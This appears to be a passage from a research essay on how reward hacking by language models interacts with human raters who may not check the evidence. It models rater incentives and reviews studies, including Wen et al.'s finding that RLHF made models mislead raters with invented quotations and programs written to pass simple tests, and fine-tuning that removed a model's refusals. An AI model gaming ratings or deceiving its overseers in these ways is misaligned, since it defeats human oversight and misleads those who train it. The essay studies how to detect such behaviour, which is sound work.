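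A small penalty of this kind would matter a great deal to a rater, because she finds nothing in 92% of her looks. If each empty look cost her 10 cents in lower evaluations, the bonus would have to rise by $1.15, to $8.80. A principal who tracks raters' speed and rewards confirmed catches could create this penalty unintentionally, because an empty search would only lower a rater's recorded speed.

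The comparison has a serious gap, though, because neither experiment included a Sam who ignored the warning signs. The Sam who searched and found no misstatement still scored well above 0, and supervisors may have thought less of one who didn't search. The results therefore show that supervisors rate a search more highly when it finds a misstatement, but not that they rate a fruitless search below no search. The seniors also knew everything about Sam's case, whereas a rater's principal may never find out that she ignored a warning.

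Rewarding empty searches can backfire. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found in three experiments that auditors who got such a reward could become less alert to warning signs on later tasks, and less willing to report severe ones. They explain in NC State's announcement of the study, *Encouraging skepticism in auditors* (2021), that auditors see the reward as an unexpected gain and then avoid anything that might put it at risk. But scepticism increased when a supervisor rewarded empty searches consistently. For a rater, that would mean knowing in advance that a justified look counts in her favour whatever she finds.

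### Expecting the model to behave like a person

The rater has to estimate g, and she looks only if her estimate is high enough. One source of error in that estimate is that people expect an AI to choose much as they would.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 Americans make nine economic decisions, such as how much money to bet or give away. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Given 100 tokens, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that the chatbot would give away 32, but GPT-4o gave away 49. In a game where two players can cooperate or betray each other, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted that the chatbot would cooperate 51% of the time, but GPT-4o did so 10% of the time.

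On a scale where 0 means the average prediction matched the human choice and 1 means it matched the AI's, every problem scored between 0.08 and 0.20. Participants also projected their own tastes. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. Memory of their earlier answers can't fully explain this, because generous participants also predicted more generosity on a problem they hadn't faced themselves. Experience with AI tools made no clear difference.

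If raters misjudge gaming in the same way, the effect could be large. Suppose a rater thinks 2% of people in the model's position would game the rating, but the model does so 10% of the time. With a score of 0.15 on the same scale, she would put g at 3.2%. She would need a bonus of about $21, compared with $7.65 if she knew the true rate.

That calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiment. Nobody in it predicted gaming, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Participants also didn't always think too well of the AI, since they expected it to be less generous than it was. But they overestimated its similarity to themselves, so an honest rater may expect too little gaming, while one who cuts corners may expect the model to do the same. Raters also see hundreds of outputs and may get warnings like Google's about Bard, so their estimates could improve in ways that would not show up in a 13-minute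 online study.

When the rater's estimate is as low as 3.2%, her expected loss from knowing falls to under 3 cents. It would be unfair to call her ignorance avoidance, because she skips the evidence only because she doesn't expect to find anything in it.

### When gaming responds to the raters

In RLHF, g changes in response to what raters do. If they don't look, gaming wins approval and becomes more common. If they look and flag it, gaming becomes rarer, until looking is no longer worth the time. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Ticket inspectors and fare dodgers play a similar game, since inspections are worthwhile only if enough passengers dodge the fare, and dodging is worthwhile only if inspections are rare.

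In the simplest version, gaming settles at the rate where the rater is indifferent between looking and not looking:

g* = c / (d·(b − L))

With L at $1.40 and d at 0.8, this gives the following rates of gaming.

| Bonus for a confirmed catch | A look costs 50 cents | A look costs 25 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 17.4% | 8.7% |
| $10 | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| $20 | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| $64 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Even a large bonus cannot eliminate gaming, because raters would then have nothing to find and would stop looking. At a bonus of $10, halving the cost of looking reduces gaming about as much as doubling the bonus.

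Once the rate of gaming has settled, a bigger bonus doesn't make raters look more often. How often they look depends on the training reward gained from each undetected case of gaming and lost from each detected one. If the two amounts are equal, gains and losses balance when raters catch half of all cases. Looking reveals gaming 80% of the time, so raters catch half by looking at 62.5% of answers, whatever the bonus. A principal who judged a bigger bonus by how many links raters opened could wrongly conclude that it had achieved nothing.

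All of this requires a bonus large enough to make catching gaming worthwhile. When a look costs 50 cents, raters have no reason to look for a bonus under about $2.03, even if every answer is gamed. If the bonus is below the $1.40 that a flag costs and k is above zero, even free evidence doesn't help. The expected loss from knowing then grows as gaming spreads, so raters have the strongest reason to look away when gaming is most common, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

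Several of the assumptions may fail. Raters learn the rate of gaming slowly. If the model games 7.3% of answers, a rater who looks at 20 has a 30% chance of catching nothing, and she might reasonably conclude that the model is fine. Detection may also get harder. The game holds the rate of catches, g·d, steady at 5.8% for a bonus of $10, so if training favours gaming that the evidence reveals only 40% of the time, gaming doubles to 14.5% of answers.

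The most doubtful assumption is that training acts like a player in a game. A fare dodger can watch the inspectors and choose the best response, but training responds only to the ratings behind the current reward model. If raters start looking more carefully, that won't affect gaming until the principal collects their new ratings and trains on them. Gaming could therefore overshoot the balance, or rise and fall around it, instead of settling there.

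Training in rounds also means that raters face one version of the model at a time, and a better version can lead to worse results. Suppose the bonus is $10 and a version games 8% of the time. Looking is barely worthwhile, so raters look, and they miss gaming in only 1.6% of answers. If the next version games 7% of the time, looking is no longer worthwhile, and the whole 7% gets through. He and colleagues prove something similar in a model of people who can delegate decisions to an AI or put effort into studying the problem themselves. Someone who overestimates the AI's likeness to people can end up worse off when the AI improves, because she delegates too readily. In their model, this never happens to a person with accurate beliefs, because she bears the consequences of her own mistakes. A rater with accurate beliefs can still leave the principal worse off when the AI improves, because the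 principal bears the consequences of the rater's mistakes.

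## Do people avoid evidence about an AI system when it is offered?

Some people avoid evidence about an AI system, at least when it might show that the AI discriminates and they earn more by following the AI's advice. This finding comes from a lending experiment, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether people refuse free information about an AI. In other experiments with AI advice, people overlooked useful information, though they had no reason to avoid it. Across all these experiments, participants approved loans, forecast students' results or answered questions about films, and none rated outputs to train a model.

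### Two borrowers and an optional explanation

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on real loans of $10,000. Participants numbered 2,512, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*. They reviewed pairs of requests from unemployed people who needed money to live on, and saw details such as each borrower's income, race, sex and family size. The AI estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

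Chan randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of pay. Some got a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others got $1 if the borrowers repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. Only the second group had a financial reason to follow the AI.

The explanations relied on SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the facts behind it by averaging how much each fact changes the result across combinations of the others. Suppose a model gives a typical borrower a 20% risk of default. A gap in employment alone raises the risk to 60%, being a woman alone raises it to 30%, and the two together raise it to 90%. Being a woman adds 10 points without the gap and 30 points with it, so SHAP attributes the average, 20 points, to her sex and the other 50 points of the increase to the gap. A loan officer who reads this knows that following the AI means penalising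 the borrower for being a woman.

In the trial's public registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) planned to always show some participants the explanation, never show it to others, and let the rest choose. Some of those who could choose first got a hint that the AI might use financial factors, some got a hint that it might use demographics, and some got no hint. In a separate variation, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and sex with whether their phone numbers were odd or even.

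In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see its explanation. This gap alone doesn't show avoidance, because the explanation takes longer to read than the prediction, which is a risk label. Better evidence is that participants whose pay depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

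Altiorem also gives the 8.8 points as a relative change of 19.5%, which implies a starting rate of about 45%. Basing pay on repayment lowered that rate to about 36% if it was the share of participants on fixed pay who looked, or raised it to about 54% if it was the share who skipped.

The gap was about 10 points when Chan pointed out that the explanation could be used to audit fairness. It shrank when he presented explanations as purely financial, and almost disappeared when he replaced race and sex with phone numbers.

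### The same explanation, wanted or refused

Participants who stood to earn money from repayment wanted the prediction more than the other group did, but they wanted the explanation less, mainly when it might show that they were profiting from discrimination. If anything, their financial stake should have made them want more information. Laziness alone should have affected both groups equally, because reading the explanation took the same effort whatever a participant earned. Their greater interest in the prediction also makes it hard to argue that they were simply paying less attention. Chan considers the results consistent with willful ignorance, a motive that economists had earlier studied in games about sharing money.

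Being paid on repayment accounts for only a small part of the skipping. If between 54% and 64% of participants paid this way skipped the explanation, the extra 8.8 percentage points make up about 14 to 16% of those skips. The rest would probably have happened on fixed pay too. Some people on fixed pay may also have been avoiding something, such as an awkward choice between two strangers in need, so avoidance could account for a larger share of the skips, though still far from all of them.

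The gap could also arise without anyone being afraid of what the explanation would show. Participants who intended to take the dollar whatever the explanation revealed had no use for it, while those on fixed pay might have wanted it to decide whether the recommendation was fair. This would produce a gap only when demographics were involved, as Chan found. The comparison from the dictator games would help to distinguish the two accounts. If people skip the explanation because seeing it would lead them to override the AI, participants whose pay depends on repayment should override it less often when the explanation is optional than when they have to see it.

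Some people do act on the information when they get it. According to Altiorem, explanations showing that race and sex had raised a borrower's risk score made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally. That is a relative increase of 40.6%, from about 18% to about 26%. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy didn't explain the change. About three in four still didn't treat the borrowers equally after learning about the penalty, so ignorance probably changed how most participants felt about the decision more than what they decided.

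Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. In another part of the experiment, participants could cut the bonus of a loan officer who had made a selfish decision, paying one cent for each dollar they removed. They took 13.3% of the earnings of officers who were paid on repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out about the bias. A rater might therefore expect little sympathy from a principal who can see that she chose not to look at the evidence. But punishment cost almost nothing in this experiment, and the punishers knew that the officer had chosen not to look, whereas a rater can say that she ran out of time.

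### The registered plan and the reported results

The main findings match the registered plan fairly well. Chan registered two primary outcomes, the choice to see the explanation and the choice to see the prediction, and the headline result is based on them. The loan decisions and the penalties were secondary outcomes. He planned for 2,500 participants and had 2,512. The September 2025 registration, which he last changed the day before the trial was due to start, includes the hints about financial factors and demographics and the phone-number variation.

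In the version registered that March, Chan planned to have participants divide a single $10,000 loan between two borrowers, either 90/10 or 50/50. By September, he had changed the design so that participants decided whether to approve one loan or two. This makes the fair option easier to choose, because treating the borrowers equally no longer takes money away from the safer one. Both versions exclude people who failed bot, attention or comprehension checks. That is a sensible precaution, but the remaining participants are probably more careful than the average online worker.

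The registration gives less protection against a chance finding because its public part includes no prediction about which groups will skip more, and the analysis plan is available only on request. The experiment also has many conditions for its size. If Chan divided participants evenly among the five explanation conditions, each pay group had at most about 250 people who got the demographic hint. A 10-point gap between two groups of that size has a standard error of more than 4 points. The difference between two such gaps has a standard error of more than 6 points, so even a fall from 10 points to zero could be due to chance. Pooling conditions and adjusting for participants' characteristics would make these estimates more precise, but the overall effect of pay is still more reliable than the claim that it depends on the hint.

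The 80% figure for predictions also comes from a smaller group, because the plan was to let only a quarter of participants choose whether to see one.

### Undervaluing an explanation with nothing to hide

Chan's other experiment removed the conflict between money and fairness. Participants guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, with help from an AI that had labelled the borrower high risk. They could buy a one-line explanation naming the main reason for the label. Each participant stated the most she would pay, and she got the explanation if her bid met a randomly set price. Under this method, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the explanation is worth to her.

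Participants made one bid at the start and another after reading a private note, which said that the borrower's two-year gap in employment was for an accredited training course. In the AI's training data, such gaps usually meant that the person had lost a job, so the AI would have been wrong to count this one against the borrower. The explanation would show whether the AI had made this mistake.

A hypothetical example shows why the note should have raised the bids. Suppose a participant earns $1 for correctly guessing whether a borrower defaulted, and there is an even chance that the gap caused the borrower's high-risk label. If the gap caused it, the borrower's real chance of default is 30%. If something else did, the chance is 80%. Without the explanation, the average chance is 55%, so her best guess is that the borrower defaulted, which is right 55% of the time. With the explanation, she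 can guess that the borrower repaid if the gap caused the label and defaulted if it didn't, which is right 75% of the time. The explanation is therefore worth 20 cents to her. Before she read the note, the explanation was worth nothing for accuracy, because she had no reason to doubt the label in either case.

In *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), participants' bids for an AI explanation fell by 25.6% after they read a note, but rose by 23.7% when a short tutorial took them through the two possible cases. The study planned for 1,000 participants, all of whom would first bid without the note. The fall alone could therefore mean that people had lost interest by the second offer, but the order was the same for those who got the tutorial, and their bids rose. The tutorial may have done more than correct their reasoning, because teaching people why an explanation is useful also suggests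 that the experimenter expects them to want it.

Expert raters could easily make the same mistake. A rater who knows that a transport authority changed how it counts passengers in 2017 has more reason than most to open the report behind a claim about that year, because she could tell whether the model had compared incompatible figures. But she may skip it because she feels she already knows enough. She has nothing to fear from the result, so a principal who treated her as evasive would be addressing the wrong problem.

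Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) offer a useful way to think about these cases in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, a position paper with no experiment. They borrow the idea that people judge information by whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will add to their understanding. A loan officer who skips a fairness audit may expect the results to make them feel worse. A participant who underbids for an explanation has misjudged how much it would help. A long-time user may skip an explanation because she wrongly thinks she already understands the system.

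### Explanations that people barely read

People don't always read an AI's explanation when it is shown to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident while studying trust, in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Participants recruited online predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They chose once on their own, then saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and chose again. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

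In the later round of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% failed to follow it. Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well, and a participant who noticed it might also have ignored such an odd request. But the time people spent also suggests that they often didn't read the explanations carefully. In 44.8% of cases across the 283 participants in the analysis, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

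People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, so quick choices were not an obvious sign of laziness. They were probably the easy ones. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, about the same as the AI's own accuracy.

When the AI agreed with their first choice, participants took only 54% as long to make their final choice as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people want to understand a suggestion only when they have reason to question it. But disagreement slowed participants who got no explanation by about the same proportion, so much of the extra time was probably spent deciding whether to change their minds rather than reading explanations.

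This makes gaming harder to detect. An answer games the rating by looking like one the rater would approve, so it will tend to agree with her first impression. She then has the least reason to examine the evidence when doing so matters most, and neglecting it would be rational inattention.

Closer reading might not have helped these participants much either. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Among those with no experience of AI who read explanations written as text, the figures were 76.7% and 73.3%. The text was persuasive, but it hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. These comparisons are exploratory, and some split the participants into small groups.

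### Fewer people admit that they don't know

A rater who doubts her own judgment has a reason to look further or report that she can't tell. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know*," found that an available AI answer removes much of that doubt, even when the answer is wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let participants decline to answer. They picked details that rarely appear in online text, and the AI they used was wrong almost every time.

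In the experiments that paid for accuracy, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing by declining. The table shows how often participants declined.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
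| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In Study 2, payment did not clearly change how often people declined. Participants in that study also had to rate their confidence, which may have encouraged them to guess, and they heard about the payments only once. Study 3 dropped the ratings and repeated the payment rule before every question. Payment then raised the share who declined from 2% to 8% among people with access to AI, still far below the 32% among unpaid people without AI. Payment also reduced how often people consulted the AI, from 5.3 of the six questions to 4.5.

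In Study 3, participants with payment and AI access got about 16% of the questions right and most of the rest wrong. That works out to a loss of roughly 6 cents a question, so they would have done better to decline every question. Participants didn't seem to notice when they were doing badly. In Study 2, the AI's wrong answers raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

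Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was bad. This seems too strong, because participants didn't know the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. Someone whose chatbot usually answers questions about films correctly might reasonably trust it here, and several newer models the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly. As IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* points out, their paper has not yet been peer reviewed and doesn't establish why people became more willing to answer.

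Whatever the cause, the participants weren't avoiding evidence, since the only evidence they could open was the AI's answer and most were eager to see it. Study 4 is the closest to a rating page because the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. If the effect carries over, a rater who would have admitted ignorance when given only the question may feel able to judge once she has read the model's confident answer. She would then leave the source closed because she no longer felt any doubt. This is an extrapolation, since a rater has to judge the answer and the participants only had to decide whether to use it.

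This kind of neglect may have little to do with AI. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the org chart* describes an experiment in which managers and executives had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. The researchers told them that the documents came from an AI tool, a human colleague called Alex or an AI colleague called Alex-3. Across 813 responses, the differences between the three labels were generally not statistically significant, except among managers whose organisations already had AI employees.

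### From the loan officer to the rater

A loan officer gains from the AI's recommendation if their pay depends on repayment. A rater paid a flat fee is more like the participants on the fixed bonus, unless rejecting an output takes her longer than approving it. If her time is worth $30 an hour, and a rejection takes three minutes to write up while an approval takes none, approving saves her $1.50 of time. That is more than the one dollar that changed behaviour in Chan's experiment. A strict time limit could have the same effect if she has enough time to approve an output but not to reject it.

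Aligning raters' pay with the principal's interests does not guarantee that they will look at the evidence. Paying loan officers based on repayment aligned their interests with the lender's, but it made them less willing to look at the explanation, because it could reveal a harm to borrowers that cost the lender nothing. Gaming, by contrast, harms the principal, so paying raters for the true quality of the outputs they approve would give them a reason to look. But true quality is hard to observe, which is why the principal needs raters. Paying them by the number of outputs they approve, or by the model's score, would recreate the problem with the lender's bonus, because each piece of bad news would cost them money.

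Raters also see a different kind of evidence. A failed test or an unsupported citation is usually a technical matter, and accepting it doesn't require a rater to think of herself as racist. It is closer to the purely financial explanations, which participants had less reason to avoid. This suggests that avoidance should be weaker among raters than among loan officers.

A financial explanation in Chan's experiment gave no one a reason to go against the AI's advice, whereas a failed test gives a rater a reason to reject the output. If loan officers were avoiding the discomfort of profiting from discrimination, raters have much less to avoid. But a rater who loses time by rejecting an output is in much the same position as the loan officers if they were avoiding information that would oblige them to give up money. Chan's comparisons can't separate these two motives, because hiding race and sex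 removed both the discomfort and the obligation.

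## Do raters miss gaming because they cannot see it or because they do not look?

Unlike the loan officers in Chan's experiment, the raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) were judging a model's outputs. They approved far more wrong outputs after RLHF, probably because the errors were harder to spot. But Wen and colleagues had already dismissed the raters who seemed to check least, and they paid the others for accuracy, so strategic ignorance had little chance to show up.

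### Three minutes for a long story

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. The first came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 3,700 words. A rater had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, given the passage, the question, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The second task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. A rater had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on test inputs of her own.

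The 35 readers came from the freelancing site Upwork and were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The ten programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers who were fully confident earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong.

Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple.

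The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve.

| Task | Wrong judgments before RLHF | Wrong judgments after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the specialised reward, readers ended up less accurate than chance. This was partly because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, so a reader who was unsure about a correct answer was marked wrong.

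### Trying harder and missing more

Raters put about as much effort into checking the model's outputs after its training as before, so laziness doesn't explain why they made more errors. Programmers spent an average of 558 of the 600 seconds allowed on each program from the trained model, up from 540 before. They also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people don't explain the increase either.

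The passage in the reading task takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed, so a reader could get through only about a fifth of it within the time limit. She had the evidence on her screen but didn't have time to examine most of it.

These measurements explain the increase better than the starting rate. Before RLHF, raters already approved 30 to 47% of the wrong outputs, and some of those approvals may have come from poor checking. Time spent on the page is a weak measure of looking, because a reader can spend three minutes on the model's argument without comparing it with the passage. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer with invented quotations containing economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Searching the passage for one of the figures might have revealed within seconds that the quotations were invented. Wen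 and colleagues don't report how often raters searched. But this rater would have earned an extra $1.50 by finding the fabrication, so haste or misplaced trust is a more likely explanation than avoidance.

The tests that programmers wrote are a better measure, and they show that raters did check the programs, but with tests that missed the errors. One program passed all four tests that a rater wrote, and the rater was certain that it was correct. It passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, so it would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of passing four of those drawn at random. But raters tended to write simple tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, which made them harder to read and led raters to rely more on their tests.

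### The dismissed raters

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and had each judge ten practice outputs. They then dismissed ten readers for very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. They also dismissed ten programmers, some for careless work, such as tests with the wrong input format, and some for cheating, such as submitting evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's.

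The screening made sense for an experiment on whether a model can fool diligent people, but it removed 22% of the readers and half of the programmers, the people most likely to show what happens when a rater doesn't look. Some of them may have tried hard and done badly; Wen and colleagues don't say how many readers fell into each group. The false positive rates in the table describe raters who had shown they would do the work, so a principal who screens less carefully should expect more approvals from people who barely checked.

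The pay also gave raters little reason to stay ignorant. Approving and rejecting paid the same, so raters had no financial reason to prefer either verdict, and a programmer who missed a bug could lose up to $8. But the pay did encourage false confidence. A programmer who had no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 by claiming to be certain either way, but only $2 by admitting she was unsure. Wen and colleagues discouraged that answer on purpose, and warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

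### Was the training realistic?

The most serious criticism concerns how the model became misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and tried to repeat part of the work. In the reading task, the training software had cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to about 480. According to Chandna and colleagues, the shortened text was not enough to determine the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could only score how good the arguments sounded. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

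Chandna and colleagues then used a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but again left out part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only the reading task with the general reward and did not repeat the human ratings.

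The original researchers reply in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software often cuts text this way, and that they withheld the passage from the specialised reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check long documents. Neither argument is fully convincing, because their paper presented the training as standard practice without mentioning the missing text, and their own raters could at least read part of each passage.

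The critique makes it much less certain that ordinary RLHF produces models this misleading. How the raters responded to the outputs is still evidence, and it matters more for whether people miss errors because they can't see them. But if better-trained models are less skilled at misleading people, difficulty would explain fewer of the mistakes real raters make, and poor checking would explain more.

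No one seems to have repeated the human study with a newer model. A related experiment suggests that training on people's reactions doesn't always make text more convincing. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. They first trained a small Llama 3.1 model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing to write persuasively, and then on persuasive arguments. The second step made the texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. They then trained the model to prefer arguments that had changed readers' minds more, which added only 0.03. But they measured changes in political opinion, and a rater checking an answer for errors may react differently.

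### When the evidence is one click away

Wen and colleagues gave raters no button for revealing more information, so they could not count how many chose not to look. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did count this in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 online participants eight claims to check, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. Participants could open two documents the AI had used, each with a single click on the same page. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and everyone earned £4.50 whatever they chose.

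Nearly all participants looked at the evidence: 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, where only 10 to 28% of participants followed links to outside sources. The difference is consistent with rational inattention, because opening a document on the same page takes less effort than following a link and finding the relevant passage. Participants who trusted the AI less also reported using the evidence more, as one would expect if people look when they think they might find something.

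Participants in the dictator games skipped free information far more often, about 40% of the time. The fact-checkers may have looked more because checking was their whole task and they had almost nothing to gain by skipping it. Refusing the AI's verdict only meant answering one follow-up question. Warren and colleagues also excluded 22 people who failed more than one attention or memory check, which probably raised the figures somewhat.

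Looking at the evidence didn't solve the problem, though. Participants accepted the AI's verdict in 36% of the cases where it was wrong. Those who got no written explanation from the AI opened all the evidence more often than the others (83%, compared with 55 to 57%), yet they accepted wrong verdicts about as often. The explanations may have told the other participants much of what was in the documents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opening them. Still, it suggests that many errors would remain even if a principal got every rater to open the evidence.

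### Asking a chatbot instead

A rater can also avoid the work by passing it to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to summarise scientific abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and writing style that 33 to 46% had used a language model. Summarising is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the rate for other tasks could have been much lower.

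More recent figures vary, partly because they measure different things:

- Nearly a third of about 800 participants on the recruitment site Prolific said they had used language models in some of their survey work, Stanford GSB reports. About two-thirds said they had never used them to help answer open-ended questions.
- Researchers at the Max Planck Institute found that nearly half of respondents copied and pasted answers, according to CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms*. Pasted text doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote it.
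- In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a researcher who looked for fully automated responses reports very little evidence of AI agents on nearly all the platforms people use. Mechanical Turk was the exception, at 16%, but he suspects old-fashioned scripted bots there.

The last result does not contradict the other two, since a person who asks a chatbot for help is still taking the survey herself.

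*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed responses that a language model seemed to have written. The true number of affected studies could be higher, because researchers with more than five years' experience noticed such responses more often (60%). Of the same 100, 58 had commissioned ratings of model outputs from online workers. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI for parts of the survey.

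None of these figures shows how often raters ask a chatbot which of two answers is better. The usual warning signs are an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, but a rater who only clicks A or B leaves no writing to examine. It is fairly certain that some raters do this, given the programmers whom Wen and colleagues dismissed. The team also disabled copying on the programming page to make consulting a chatbot harder.

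Raters who ask a chatbot to check a program are usually saving effort, which needn't involve strategic ignorance. A rater who asks whether the program works is seeking information. If the chatbot replies that the program merely looks up stored results, she learns what a strategically ignorant rater would avoid finding out. She may catch more gaming this way than by reading the code herself, since Gabor and colleagues found that a language model was very good at spotting unambiguous cheating. The principal still has reason to object, because it paid for human judgment and may be getting another model's preferences.

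If she instead asked the chatbot only for two sentences explaining why the program is good, she would get a justification with little risk of bad news, and could tell herself that she had consulted something. Repeating the question until the chatbot approves would serve the same purpose. To detect this, a principal would have to see what raters ask and what they do with an unwelcome reply, but the surveys and detection methods above record neither.

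### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published experiment seems to have tested why human raters decline evidence of gaming. The closest in design is *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), which takes its predictions from research on moral wiggle room. But it tests whether AI models retrieve optional safety evidence before they act, so it can't show what human raters would do.

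An experiment could test this with programs that all pass their visible tests, 30% of which fail a hidden suite. Raters would be randomly assigned to three groups. One would see only the code, one would also have a button that instantly shows the hidden suite's result in one line, and one would see that line automatically. The instructions would state the 30% failure rate, so that no rater skips the button because they underestimate how common gaming is.

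Raters would also be randomly split into two halves. For one half, approving and rejecting would take the same time and pay the same. For the other, rejecting would require an unpaid three-minute write-up, so approving would save time worth about $1.50. A further group would see the result by default but could pay five cents to hide it before it appeared.

Four explanations then lead to different predictions about a rater who has approved a bad program.

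| | The code was too hard to judge | She was saving effort | She would approve anyway | She was avoiding the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button when pay is neutral | Yes | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Presses it when pay favours approval | Yes | Usually | Less often | Less often |
| Rejects the bad program if she has to see the result, when pay favours approval | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
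| Pays to hide the result | No | No | No | Yes |

Skipping the button doesn't by itself show whether a rater fears the result or doesn't care about it. Suppose that, out of every 100 raters, 20 skip the button out of carelessness under either kind of pay. When pay favours approval, another 15 skip it: nine to avoid the news, and six who would approve whatever it showed. Four more press the button, see the failure and approve anyway. If everyone who skips the button approves, the results for a bad program would be as follows.

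| Share who approve the bad program | Optional result | Forced result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral pay | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| Pay favours approval | 39% | 10% | 29 points |

Use of the button falls by 15 points, which overstates avoidance. Subtracting one difference from the other gives the true share of avoiders, 29 − 20 = 9 points, but only if carelessness is equally common under both kinds of pay. This estimate also misses raters who would approve knowingly but feel worse about it. The option to hide the result could identify them, because someone who is saving effort wouldn't pay to remove a line that takes a second to read. Some people might pay just to tidy the screen, so a comparison group should be able to pay the same amount to hide something irrelevant, such as the program's file size.

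With one bad program per rater, each of the four groups in the example would need about 470 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference at the usual 5% threshold. That makes nearly 1,900 raters, still fewer than Chan recruited. The groups that see only the code or can choose to hide the result would add to that total.

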